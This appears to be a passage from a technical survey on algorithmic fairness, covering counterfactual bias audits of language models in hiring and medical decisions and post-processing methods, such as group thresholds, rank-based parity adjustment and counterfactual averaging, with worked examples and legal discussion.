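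A model may still be biased when a demographic edit and a paraphrase change its answers equally often, because the changes may go in different directions. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions about pain relief for male patients. Changing the patients to women alters 140 decisions, with 110 patients losing treatment and 30 gaining it. Paraphrasing the cases also alters 140 decisions, but 70 patients lose treatment and 70 gain it. Both edits change 14% of decisions, but the first lowers the treatment rate by 8 percentage points, while the paraphrase leaves it unchanged.

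The share of changed answers, called the flip rate, also misses changes that do not cross the threshold. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer stays the same. The Kullback–Leibler divergence detects this by comparing the probabilities P before the edit with the probabilities Q after it:

KL = Σ P(k) × log(P(k)/Q(k))

The sum, taken over every possible answer k, is about 0.05 here and would be zero if nothing had changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric version that compares both sets of probabilities with their average. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, these two measures detected effects far more often than the flip rate did, but neither shows the direction of a change.

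For direction, they use a regression:

change in score = β × d + error

The variable d is 1 for a swap from male to female and −1 for a swap from female to male. In a test on biographies of professors and nurses, two Qwen models had to name each person's profession. The score was the log-odds of "professor", and β was about −0.5. Changing a biography from male to female therefore lowered the log-odds by about half a unit, a clear bias in the expected direction. A shift of that size would reduce a probability of 50% to 38%, but the models were usually so certain that few answers changed. The larger model's flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases.

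They also revisited DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios in which earlier researchers had reported discrimination by Claude 2.0. On the Llama models, some demographic effects were as large as one unit of log-odds, but the demographic effect was not significantly larger than the effect of paraphrasing in any of the 14 comparisons. This does not refute the original finding, which concerned a different model.

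A paraphrase may change the meaning, which makes the baseline too high and real effects harder to detect. MedPerturb also has too little data to rule out small effects. The results therefore show that many reported effects of gender and race need stronger evidence, not that they are zero.

### Language models in hiring

Recent hiring audits differ on whether language models favour any group, and on which group. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. This table gives some of the gaps in callback rates, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean higher callback rates for white or male names.

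| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was also the only one that significantly favoured white or male names. Most of the later models significantly favoured Black names, women's names or both, by up to 3.01 points for race and 5.80 for gender. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in how models are trained to match human preferences reversed the bias. They did not test this, and one old model is weak evidence of a trend. In the experiment by Gaebler and colleagues, GPT-3.5 rated women and minority applicants higher. The direction of the bias therefore seems to depend on the task as well as the model, unless the two teams used versions of GPT-3.5 that behaved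 differently.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found that models consistently estimated higher salaries for men. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models to estimate a salary, each acting as either a regular recruiter or a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The models included members of the DeepSeek and Llama families, some of which favoured women in the callback test.

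Other audits found almost no bias. Vohra and Ravikiran changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical triage. According to *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the 36 comparisons they planned in advance remained significant after correction for multiple testing. In *Minimal But Conditional* (2026), published in *Analytics*, Vasileios Pavlopoulos reports very small effects of race and gender across 30,384 controlled evaluations with three models. The effects stayed small when Pavlopoulos made the candidates weaker, the instructions more casual and the job description more focused on "culture fit". One model did react to a few explicit signals of minority status.

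Part of the disagreement comes from what the auditors changed. Keita and colleagues changed names, titles and pronouns, but they also changed descriptions. A woman might be an "understanding" professional and "people manager", while a man was a "technical" professional and "technical lead". An employer could consider those descriptions relevant to pay. In a follow-up with 300 résumés and four models, they gave both versions the same descriptions. The male name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimates of three models when the models acted as a regular recruiter, but of only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where this effect was detectable, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the original gap.

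Names can also signal education, income or citizenship, so even changing the name does not isolate race, however the auditor defines race. Using many names at least prevents one unusual name from determining the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 first names and gives the male and female versions within each racial group the same surname, so surnames cannot create a gap between men and women.

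The type of answer requested also affects an audit's results. In a Manhattan Institute report, Rozado (2026) describes a study in which language models chose between a man and a woman with matched qualifications. They chose the woman more often, but their ratings were closer to equal when they assessed each résumé separately. A small preference can decide a forced choice between equals without being large enough to change a rating on a coarse scale. Vohra and Ravikiran similarly found that switching between rating and ranking had effects comparable to those of the demographic changes. An audit should therefore request the same type of answer from the model as the employer does.

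Realistic prompts may also reveal a bias that a simple test misses. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks, in which instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic details about the job. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates. Pavlopoulos also added realistic language but still found very small effects, so context alone does not explain the difference in results.

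A result near zero could also come from a model that cannot judge résumés. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that many models did not consistently choose the better-qualified candidate. Pavlopoulos guarded against this by first confirming that the models responded to real differences in quality. The study also used equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance. Passing such a test is better evidence of fairness than a non-significant result, which may only mean that the sample was too small.

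Audits that make many comparisons without correction can instead flag differences that arose by chance. If 36 independent comparisons all have a true effect of zero, there is an 84% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, calculated nine fairness measures for ten versions of each résumé. One of the borderline warnings was for the neutral version, which had no demographic signal.

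Pavlopoulos and Vohra and Ravikiran provide good evidence that large effects of names are not universal. The callback gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models are mostly below two percentage points, and other studies could easily miss gaps that small. Even a one-point gap would mean 1,000 fewer callbacks for a group of 100,000 applicants. All these experiments used the researchers' own instructions, whereas an employer's system may add filters and thresholds. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminate, but tests of general-purpose models cannot establish what those tools did.

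### Open-ended answers

Many models write advice or summaries instead of choosing from a list, and they can phrase the same advice differently each time they run. The auditor therefore has to decide which differences would matter, such as a less urgent recommendation for one patient, and measure those instead of checking for identical wording.

Keita and colleagues counted words associated with warmth and agency in the models' written recommendations. Recommendations for the female versions of the résumés contained more warmth words and fewer agency words. Most of this difference came from the models repeating descriptions the researchers had put in the résumés, and changing only the name, title and pronouns rarely had a significant effect. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues had models summarise résumés and found meaningful differences between demographic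 groups.

Another approach uses a language model as a judge. The company October tested its own assistants on pairs of invented users who differed in a demographic detail, and a model scored each pair of answers for differences in quality, respect and treatment. October's *Prompt Bias Testing* (2026) reports that 6 of 821 pairs, or 0.73%, reached the threshold for review. The company excluded another 221 pairs because the demographic change never reached the assistant, and including them would have made the rate look lower. The result depends on the judge, which may share the assistants' biases or overlook subtle condescension. An auditor could check the judge by having people score some of the same pairs and by measuring how often it flags pairs that differ only in a paraphrase.

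### When group membership is relevant

Auditors normally treat any systematic difference in a swap test as suspicious, but some tasks call for different answers. A doctor should consider ovarian problems when a woman has lower abdominal pain but not when a man does, so a model that gave both patients the same answer would be wrong. Yang and colleagues stress that their method measures sensitivity to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. MedPerturb excludes questions about conditions such as ovarian and prostate cancer, so that changing a patient's gender should not affect the right answer to the remaining questions.

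An auditor who keeps such cases needs a standard for how much the answers should differ, such as independent clinical judgements of both versions. The model is biased if its answers differ more or less than the medical evidence supports. Some edits produce impossible cases, such as a pregnant man, and the model's response to these is poor evidence of how it treats real patients.

Relevance can be less obvious in hiring. The résumés that Keita and colleagues created for Arab, Asian and Hispanic candidates mentioned a language as well as community organisations. A model that preferred one of these candidates for a job with bilingual customers might be responding to a useful skill. To find out, an auditor could add the same language to every version and see whether the preference remains.

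## Adjusting a trained model to meet a statistical criterion

When an audit finds a gap between groups, the model's owner can often close it with post-processing, which requires each person's score and group. Adjusting for equalized odds, unlike adjusting for demographic parity, also requires past cases with known labels.

### Equalized odds from group thresholds

Lowering a threshold raises both the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives a curve, known as the ROC curve. Hardt and colleagues use these curves to find an adjustment that satisfies equalized odds:

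1. Draw a separate curve for each group from past cases.
2. Add the points that randomization can reach. Applying one threshold to a random share of a group and another threshold to the rest gives a weighted average of the two points on the curve.
3. Keep only the points that every group can reach.
4. Choose the point where errors cost least.

In an invented example, 80% of loan applicants in each of two groups would repay. A lender loses 6 on each bad loan and misses a profit of 1 on each reliable borrower it rejects. The table gives three points on each group's curve, which is straight between them. The last column gives the lender's loss if both groups have group 1's rates.

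| False positive rate | True positive rate, group 0 | True positive rate, group 1 | Loss per 100 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 50% | 52 |
| 20% | 80% | 70% | 48 |
| 50% | 94% | 85% | 72 |

The score predicts repayment less well in group 1, so group 1's curve limits what both groups can reach. The cheapest common point has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 70%. Group 1 reaches it with a single threshold. For group 0, the lender can apply the threshold from the first row with probability 75% and the one from the last row with probability 25%:

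False positive rate: 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 50% = 20%

True positive rate: 0.75 × 62% + 0.25 × 94% = 70%

Group 0 applicants above the stricter threshold always get a loan, those below the looser one never do, and those in between have a one-in-four chance. Equal opportunity is easier to achieve because the lender only has to match the true positive rates, which one fixed threshold per group can do. If a model outputs only a yes or no, its owner can still reverse a chosen share of the answers in each group at random.

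Hardt and colleagues applied these methods to 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers avoid default. They compared the profit under each rule with the most the lender could earn by choosing a separate threshold for each of four racial groups.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
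| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalized odds cost the lender more than equal opportunity because it required the lender to classify every group no more accurately than the group that was hardest to predict. The lender could therefore no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers.

### Demographic parity from ranks

A lender that only says yes or no can satisfy demographic parity with thresholds that accept the same share of each group. If the number itself matters, as with a predicted salary, the whole distribution of predictions has to match. Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, do this by finding a person's rank within their own group, looking up the score at that rank in every group, and averaging those scores:

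adjusted score = Σ p_b × Q_b(F_a(s))

Here s is the original score of a person in group a, and F_a(s) is the share of that group scoring s or less. Q_b gives the score at the same rank in group b, and p_b is group b's share of the population. The sum runs over all groups.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and the score at the 70th percentile is 0.62 in one and 0.50 in the other. Everyone at the 70th percentile of either group then receives an adjusted score of (0.62 + 0.50)/2 = 0.56. If the first group made up three quarters of the population, they would receive 0.59. People keep their rank within their group, and both groups end up with the same distribution of scores, so any threshold accepts the same share of each group. However, if the original scores were calibrated, people with an adjusted score of 0.56 have a 62% chance of a positive label in one group and a 50% chance in the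 other.

Chzhen and colleagues prove that, when the original scores are the best possible predictions, no rule that satisfies demographic parity has a lower mean squared error than the adjustment. *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning* (2020) gives a similar result. The adjustment also equalises the distributions of a poor model's scores between groups, but does not make the scores accurate. With scores from 10,000 people in the smaller group, the largest difference between the groups' cumulative distributions is at most about 6 percentage points on average.

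An owner who finds the drawbacks of exact parity too great can allow a small gap. *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (Wang, Zhang and Wong, 2026) derives several ways to do this, including a cap on the difference at every rank. With a cap of 0.04, the two scores in the example become 0.58 and 0.54. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* applies the same averaging within each level of a hidden trait to aim for counterfactual fairness.

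### Group thresholds against training-time methods

Many researchers have tried to improve on post-processing by changing the training data (for example, by reweighting it) or by building a fairness requirement into the learning process. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that earlier comparisons were often misleading because the competing methods started from models of different quality and satisfied the fairness criterion to different degrees.

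Suppose model A, trained without a fairness requirement, is 80% accurate with a 20-point gap in error rates, while model B, trained to be fair, is 78% accurate with a 5-point gap. Neither is better on both measures. Cruz and Hardt compare such models by "unprocessing" B, which means choosing new group thresholds that maximise its accuracy regardless of the gap. If B's accuracy rises to 79%, A has the better underlying scores, and thresholds that reduce A's gap to 5 points can be expected to do at least as well as the original B. If it rises to 81%, fairness training produced better scores, and the thresholds should be applied to B's scores instead.

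For each dataset, Cruz and Hardt trained 1,000 models, 50 versions of each of 20 algorithms. Four algorithms were standard, and the other 16 included one of five fairness methods. They unprocessed every model, picked the most accurate, and adjusted its thresholds to allow gaps of various sizes. Across 11,000 models in 11 evaluation scenarios on 6 datasets, this adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every size of gap, within the margin of error.

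Fairness training can still be useful. On three of the five census datasets, a model trained with a fairness method produced the most accurate underlying scores. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may be one reason, since some of these methods take about ten times as long to train. The study also covered only tabular data, where standard algorithms may already produce scores close to the best possible. Hardt and colleagues had proved that adjusting such scores gives nearly the best predictor that satisfies equalized odds. Other researchers have constructed cases where post-processing does worse, but Cruz and Hardt found no evidence of such cases in these datasets.

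*General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) also reports that a correction added after training matches training-time methods almost exactly. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found more mixed results with a widely used tool for setting group thresholds. In eight evaluations on tabular data, the tool reduced the demographic parity gap in 9 of 14 cases where the gap had been above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of 4 cases where the gap had been below 5 points.

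Most of the failures with large gaps had practical causes. Four of the five disappeared when Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people in the test data. One dataset, for instance, had a single Native American defendant in its test set. In the fifth, the tool had chosen thresholds using the model's own training data, which the model had almost memorised. The gap grew from 24 to 36 points, but fell below 1 point when Narla chose the thresholds on fresh data. When the initial gap is small, however, there is little to gain and an adjustment can easily overshoot. In agricultural lending, a gap of 0.9 points grew to 3.1.

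### Images and text

Photographs and texts seldom come with a record of the person's group. In *OxonFair*, Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore trained a second classifier to guess the group and set a threshold for each guessed group. They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with sex as the protected attribute. For labels related to sex, the gap in true positive rates fell from 26.4 to 3.9 percentage points, while accuracy fell from 86.7% to 85.8%. The best training-time method in that comparison left a gap of 6.5 points with an accuracy of 85.6%. For labels that people had applied inconsistently, the gap was 2.4 points with thresholds, compared with 17.2 for the best alternative.

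Thresholds were less reliable on text. Delaney and colleagues set them to keep the gap below 5 points on validation data. On new hate-speech data from Twitter, the gap between men and women ranged from 2.1 to 8.5 points, depending on which measure of performance they maximised. This was still smaller than the original gap of 21.4 points and the 13.2 points left by the best training-time method. On comments grouped by religion, thresholds left a gap of 2.4 to 4.8 points, compared with 3.7 for the best alternative. Using people's true groups instead of guesses brought no reliable improvement, so Delaney and colleagues attribute the unreliability mainly to the small number of hateful examples.

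Surana (2026), in *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, found almost no benefit from using separate thresholds for online comments that mention different identities. The thresholds were meant to bring each identity's error rate closer to the rate for comments that mention no identity. The gap fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments mentioning white people, and it grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments mentioning Muslims. The test data had fewer than 300 comments of each kind, so the second change amounts to about five comments.

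Surana's explanation is that thresholds can correct a model that scores a whole group slightly too high, but this model's bias was concentrated in a few harmless comments with very high scores. No threshold could separate these comments from toxic ones with the same scores. The two training-time methods in the study did not achieve equal error rates either.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, developed a training-time method and a post-processing method and tested each on CelebA and tabular data. They compared each method only with others of its type, so the results do not show which type is better. Using both methods on the same model rarely helped. On two tabular datasets, the combination usually performed between the two methods used separately.

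The evidence for group thresholds is therefore strong on tabular data, encouraging on images and mixed on text. No study of images or text has matched the scale of Cruz and Hardt's comparison.

### Using group membership at the moment of decision

A lender that uses group thresholds must know or guess each applicant's group. It may reject one applicant and accept another with the same score because they belong to different groups, which looks like disparate treatment under US law. Since 1991, Title VII has also barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Delaney and colleagues call their method "a form of positive discrimination" and accept that the law may rule it out in many situations.

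The main argument for separate thresholds is that they correct a fault in the score. If a score identifies reliable borrowers less well in one group, a common threshold rejects more of that group's reliable borrowers. Separate thresholds can give reliable borrowers in both groups the same chance of a loan. Hardt and colleagues compare some such adjustments to affirmative action, but defend them as moving the "burden of uncertainty" from the protected group to the decision-maker.

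An employer might also cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the Supreme Court said that an employer may take race-conscious steps to avoid a disparate impact if it has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. But the employer in that case lost, and the ruling did not lift the ban on separate cutoffs. The defence also weakens wherever governments withdraw disparate-impact rules, since employers then have less liability to avoid.

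Training a model to satisfy demographic parity may not avoid the legal problem. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) found that the more strongly they pushed a neural network towards parity, the more accurately they could recover race or sex from its internal state. They could also closely reproduce such a network's decisions by combining an ordinary classifier with one that predicts the protected attribute. They conclude that training for parity and combining the two classifiers both involve disparate treatment and are probably unlawful in many situations in the United States.

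The same finding could support the opposite conclusion, because a court that accepted networks trained for parity would have less reason to reject thresholds that do the same thing openly and are easier to inspect. The 1991 ban appears to rule out separate cutoffs for employment tests. Elsewhere, their legality depends on the statute and on whether a court sees the adjustment as a correction or a preference.

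### Randomized decisions

In the lending example, two applicants from group 0 with the same score between the two thresholds could receive different decisions by chance. Narla noticed this when identical runs of the threshold tool gave different results. Fixing the tool's random seed made the results repeatable, but it did not give a rejected applicant any better reason for the decision.

An owner can avoid randomization by choosing equal opportunity, or sometimes by accepting a small gap in error rates. In an example from Cruz and Hardt, allowing a gap of 5 percentage points made randomization unnecessary.

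### Levelling down

Without a fairness requirement, the lender in the example would choose a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, with true positive rates of 80% in group 0 and 70% in group 1. Equalized odds lowers group 0's true positive rate to 70% and leaves group 1's rates unchanged, so one in ten reliable borrowers in group 0 loses a loan while nobody in group 1 gains one.

The lender could instead raise group 1's true positive rate to 80% by lowering the threshold for that group. The lender would then make more bad loans, which would add 16 to its losses per 100 applicants in group 1. Making decisions worse for group 0 adds only 8 per 100 applicants in that group. If the groups are the same size, a lender that minimises its losses will therefore make group 0 worse off.

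Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this "levelling down" and blame the field's habit of measuring fairness only by equality. They draw on a long-standing objection in moral philosophy, that someone who cares only about equality must prefer a world where everyone is equally badly off to one where some people are better off than others. Egalitarians can reply that equality is one good among several, so levelling down may be better in one respect but worse overall. Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds on the practical ground that it gives a company a reason to collect better data on the group whose outcomes it predicts least accurately. Until the company does so, reliable borrowers in the other group are among those made worse off.

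In a possible real case from Narla's results, a model of loan defaults flagged borrowers in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. After the adjustment the ratio was 0.97, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers at every income level, up from less than 4%. Only 20% defaulted. Part of the increase came from a change in the accuracy measure that the tool maximised, rather than from the fairness requirement.

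A model's owner can guard against levelling down by setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equality. Delaney and colleagues did this on CelebA by requiring a true positive rate of at least 90% for both sexes. Separate thresholds for the two sexes met the requirement with an average accuracy of 81.8%, compared with 77.6% when they shifted the original model's threshold by the same amount for everyone.

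### Causes that thresholds leave in place

Changing a threshold does not change the score, so Surana's model would still treat the mention of an identity as a sign of toxicity at any threshold. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) argues more generally that post-processing tends to address symptoms instead of root causes. *DetoxAI* (2025), a toolkit for image models, therefore also includes methods that alter a network's internal representations.

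Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting a model only when better features and more data are no longer an option. Even then, the adjustment depends on the accuracy of the labels used to fit it. In the earlier example of two unevenly policed groups, the model flagged innocent people far more often in one group, but this method would have left the model unchanged because it already satisfied equalized odds for recorded arrests.

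## Adjusting a trained model to meet a causal criterion

A model's owner can set group thresholds from a table of scores, groups and labels. Meeting a causal criterion usually requires more knowledge, such as how group membership affects the model's inputs. The causal knowledge required ranges from none for the simplest method to a complete causal graph for the most selective.

### Averaging over both values of the attribute

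The simplest method runs the model twice on each person, once with each value of the protected attribute, and averages the two scores:

adjusted score = ½ [f(x, 0) + f(x, 1)]

Here f is the trained model and x is everything in the person's record except the attribute. *CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) calls this counterfactual averaging. It works on any model that takes the attribute as an input and returns a score. The owner does not need to retrain the model or know which group the person belongs to. People with the same record get the same score whatever their group, which is not true of group thresholds.

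Arévalo and Oliva tested the method on the Adult income data (with sex as the attribute), COMPAS (race) and German credit records (age above or below 25). This table gives results for two of their three model types, before and after averaging. Gaps are in percentage points, and the last column averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

| Data and model | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
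|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 84.6% → 84.3% | 18.7 → 11.6 | 9.6 → 0.8 |
| Adult, random forest | 84.1% → 84.5% | 19.3 → 18.4 | 8.5 → 7.9 |
| COMPAS, logistic regression | 66.6% → 66.5% | 23.6 → 16.3 | 20.3 → 13.1 |
| COMPAS, random forest | 66.2% → 65.5% | 18.3 → 13.4 | 14.9 → 10.1 |
| German credit, logistic regression | 74.2% → 73.8% | 10.7 → 5.1 | 9.6 → 3.2 |
| German credit, random forest | 75.5% → 75.4% | 6.0 → 4.3 | 4.4 → 2.2 |

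Accuracy hardly changed, but most gaps remained large. On COMPAS, adjusting the logistic regression for equalized odds cut its error-rate gap to 0.2 points but lowered accuracy to 62.0%.

Averaging moves each score by half the difference between the model's two outputs. If the model does not use the attribute, the two outputs are identical and the score stays the same. The random forest on the Adult data probably relied little on the sex column, since other columns, such as marital status, carry much of the same information. The original COMPAS score does not use race, so averaging would leave its racial gap in false positive rates unchanged.

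COMPAS is also a counterexample to one of the paper's theorems, which states that the remaining gap in error rates is at most half the average difference between the two outputs. For COMPAS that limit would be zero, but a gap remains. Another theorem guarantees demographic parity if the other features are independent of the attribute, but then any model that ignored the attribute would satisfy parity.

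Counterfactual averaging therefore removes the direct effect of the attribute and leaves the indirect and spurious effects. It can also make a counterfactually fair model unfair. In the earlier example, belonging to group 1 lowered an applicant's test score by 10 points, and the rating X + 10A offset this. Averaging over both values of A turns the rating into X + 5. An applicant in group 1 who scored 60 now gets a rating of 65, but in group 0 the same applicant would have scored 70 and got a rating of 75.

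### Averaging over two versions of the person

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, change the whole record instead of the attribute alone. The owner estimates the features x′ that a person in group a would have had in the other group, b, and combines the model's two predictions:

adjusted score = p_a × f(x, a) + p_b × f(x′, b)

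The weights are the groups' shares of the population. For the applicant who scored 60, x′ is 70. If the same applicant were in group 0, the actual score would be 70 and the counterfactual score 60. Both calculations average the same two predictions with the same weights, so they give the same result. If the counterfactual features are correct, this "plug-in" method makes any trained model counterfactually fair.

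Zhou and colleagues also prove that if the original predictions are the best possible, no counterfactually fair predictor has a lower mean squared error than the adjusted one. The increase in error is

p_a × p_b × average of (m_a(U) − m_b(U))²

where m_a(U) is the expected outcome in group a for someone with background factors U. Suppose the groups are the same size and belonging to one of them lowers everyone's expected outcome by 0.2. The mean squared error then rises by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01, and no other counterfactually fair method can avoid this. If the attribute has no effect on the outcome, fairness costs nothing.

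Both results assume that background factors are independent of the group, and that a person's features and group determine those factors exactly. In practice, the owner has only an estimate of x′. If the estimate is off by at most ε, and the model's prediction changes by at most L for each unit of change in the features, the adjusted predictions for the two versions of a person differ by at most L × ε.

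Suppose the model's score is the test score divided by 100, and the model's owner believes that group membership lowers the test score by 4 points when it actually lowers it by 10. With groups of equal size, the applicant who scored 60 gets 0.62, the average of 0.60 and 0.64. The same applicant in group 0 would get 0.68, the average of 0.70 and 0.66. The adjustment narrows the difference from 0.10 to 0.06, which is exactly the limit of 0.01 × 6.

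This limit is useful only to someone who knows how large ε could be. The owner cannot measure ε and has to rely on expert judgement, as with unmeasured confounding. The estimated features may also describe a person unlike anyone in the training data, for whom the model predicts badly. Zhou and colleagues suggest training the model further on these counterfactual records with their original labels, a form of counterfactual data augmentation.

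Guldogan and colleagues tested the plug-in method on the law school data and on short biographies from which a model predicted one of 28 professions. They first assumed that their own fitted causal models gave the true counterfactuals. On the law school data, the method removed the effect of race on the predictions and raised the mean squared error from 0.758 to 0.828. A predictor that used only the background factors had almost the same error, 0.829. On the biographies, the method lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 79.5%.

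They then added random noise to the counterfactuals. To measure unfairness, they took the sets of plausible answers for the two versions of a person and calculated what share of all those answers appeared in only one set.

| Share not in common | Law school | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41% | 20% |
| Plug-in method, exact counterfactuals | 0% | 0% |
| Plug-in method, noisy counterfactuals | 4% | 11% |

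More than half of the original disparity returned on the biographies. The two tests used amounts of noise that are not comparable, so this does not show that text is always more sensitive. Random noise is a milder test than a causal graph with a wrong arrow, because the wrong arrow would push the errors in one direction.

Guldogan and colleagues' own method leaves the predictions alone and corrects only the sets of plausible answers. It scores how badly each candidate answer fits each of the two versions of the person, averages the two scores, and keeps the answers whose average is below a cutoff. It chooses the cutoff from past cases so that the sets contain the true answer at a chosen rate. On the law school data, the sets are ranges of grades that contain the true grade 90% of the time. Making these ranges counterfactually fair increased their average length by 9% with this method and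 by 4% with the plug-in method, but the plug-in method also made the predictions less accurate.

### Ranking people at the same level of a hidden trait

The method of Generali Lince and colleagues needs an estimate of a hidden trait, such as a student's ability, but not of everything in the student's counterfactual record. Their version of counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity at each level of the trait. They therefore apply the rank adjustment of Chzhen and colleagues separately to people with similar levels:

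1. Estimate each person's trait from their features and group.
2. Divide the range of the trait into equal intervals.
3. Within each interval, rank people within their own group, and give everyone at the same rank the average of the groups' scores at that rank.

For a person in group a and interval k with an original score of s,

adjusted score = Σ p_b × Q_{b,k}(F_{a,k}(s))

As in the original formula, F gives a person's rank within their own group, Q gives the score at that rank in each group b, and p_b is that group's share of the population, but in this version F and Q cover only the people in interval k.

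The owner needs a sample of people with known groups and estimated traits, but no labels and no access to the training data. Wide intervals mix people with different levels of the trait, while narrow ones leave too few people to rank. The recommended number of intervals is

(8C²n / (K log(2Kn)))^(1/3)

rounded down, for n people in K groups. C measures how quickly the distribution of scores can change as the trait changes. With 10,000 people, two groups and C = 1, this gives 15 intervals. A group that makes up 5% of the sample would then have only about 33 people in each.

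Generali Lince and colleagues measure unfairness by the squared distance between the groups' score distributions at the same level of the trait. They prove that, with a sample of n people, the remaining unfairness is with high probability at most a constant times (log n / n)^(1/3). The extra prediction error from the limited sample shrinks at the same rate. Ignoring the logarithm, halving this bound takes eight times as many people. They also prove that, in general, no method can estimate the best fair predictor faster than n^(−1/3).

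The constant is large. With scores between −1 and 1, two groups, and C = 1, the guarantee limits unfairness to about 5.5 for 10,000 people, but unfairness on this scale can never exceed 1. The limit drops below 1 only with about 2.6 million people. The theorem therefore describes how the method improves with more data, and experiments are a better guide to how well it works on an ordinary-sized sample.

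The proofs rely on the earlier assumptions that the trait is independent of the group and can be determined exactly from the features and group. They also assume that the owner knows how to do this calculation, that scores are bounded and continuous, and that the distribution of scores changes smoothly with the trait.

In the simulation where a feature rises with the trait in one group and falls with it in the other, the original model had almost no error, so every fair method looked extremely inaccurate by comparison. The new method removed all the measured unfairness but had 101 times the original error. Predicting from the trait alone also removed it all, with 111 times the original error. Adjusting for overall parity gave 85 times the original error and left a quarter of the unfairness.

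The law school results depended heavily on whether the researchers estimated the trait with the Level 2 causal model from Kusner and colleagues or with a variational autoencoder, a type of neural network. All figures are scaled so that the original model's value is 1.

| Trait estimate and method | Error | Unfairness at the same trait level | Overall parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model: trait alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
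| Causal model: overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model: ranks within intervals | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder: trait alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder: overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
| Autoencoder: ranks within intervals | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal model, the method removed 99% of the unfairness and increased error by 5%. With the autoencoder, it removed 80% and barely increased error, but 77% of the overall gap between Black and white students remained. If estimated ability were independent of race, parity at every level of ability would imply parity overall. The remaining gap suggests that the autoencoder's estimate of ability still differed by race, so the adjustment treated much of the racial gap as a difference in ability.

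An owner who thinks full fairness reduces accuracy too much can mix the original and adjusted scores. In theory, an equal mixture leaves a quarter of the original unfairness and adds a quarter of the squared error that full fairness would add.

### Correcting for past interventions

Counterfactual equalized odds compares people by how they would have fared without an intervention. To apply it, the model's owner must know what influenced past decisions to intervene, but doesn't need to know how race or sex shaped people's records. *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2021) combines this knowledge with the random changes to yes-or-no predictions that Hardt and colleagues used.

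The first step is to estimate Y⁰, each person's outcome without the intervention, with the correction that Coston and colleagues used. It is called "doubly robust" because only one of its two models has to be right. Writing Ỹ for the corrected value, the false positive rate in a group is

sum of Ŷ × (1 − Ỹ) / sum of (1 − Ỹ)

where both sums run over the members of the group. The true positive rate uses Ỹ in place of 1 − Ỹ.

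The owner then chooses two probabilities for each group, the chance k of keeping a positive prediction and the chance t of changing a negative prediction to a positive one. The new false positive rate is k × FPR + t × (1 − FPR), and the same formula with TPR in place of FPR gives the new true positive rate. Because these formulas are linear in k and t, standard software can find the probabilities that equalise the rates across groups with the lowest expected loss.

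Suppose the estimated false and true positive rates are 30% and 80% in one group and 10% and 60% in the other. The owner can change one in six of the first group's positive predictions to negative, and one in six of the second group's negative predictions to positive. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 25% and a true positive rate of 67%.

In the earlier tutoring example, the model seemed unfair to boys only because some of the boys it flagged had passed with a tutor's help. An ordinary adjustment for equalized odds might remove flags from boys who needed a tutor. The counterfactual version would leave the model unchanged if the estimates of Y⁰ were accurate.

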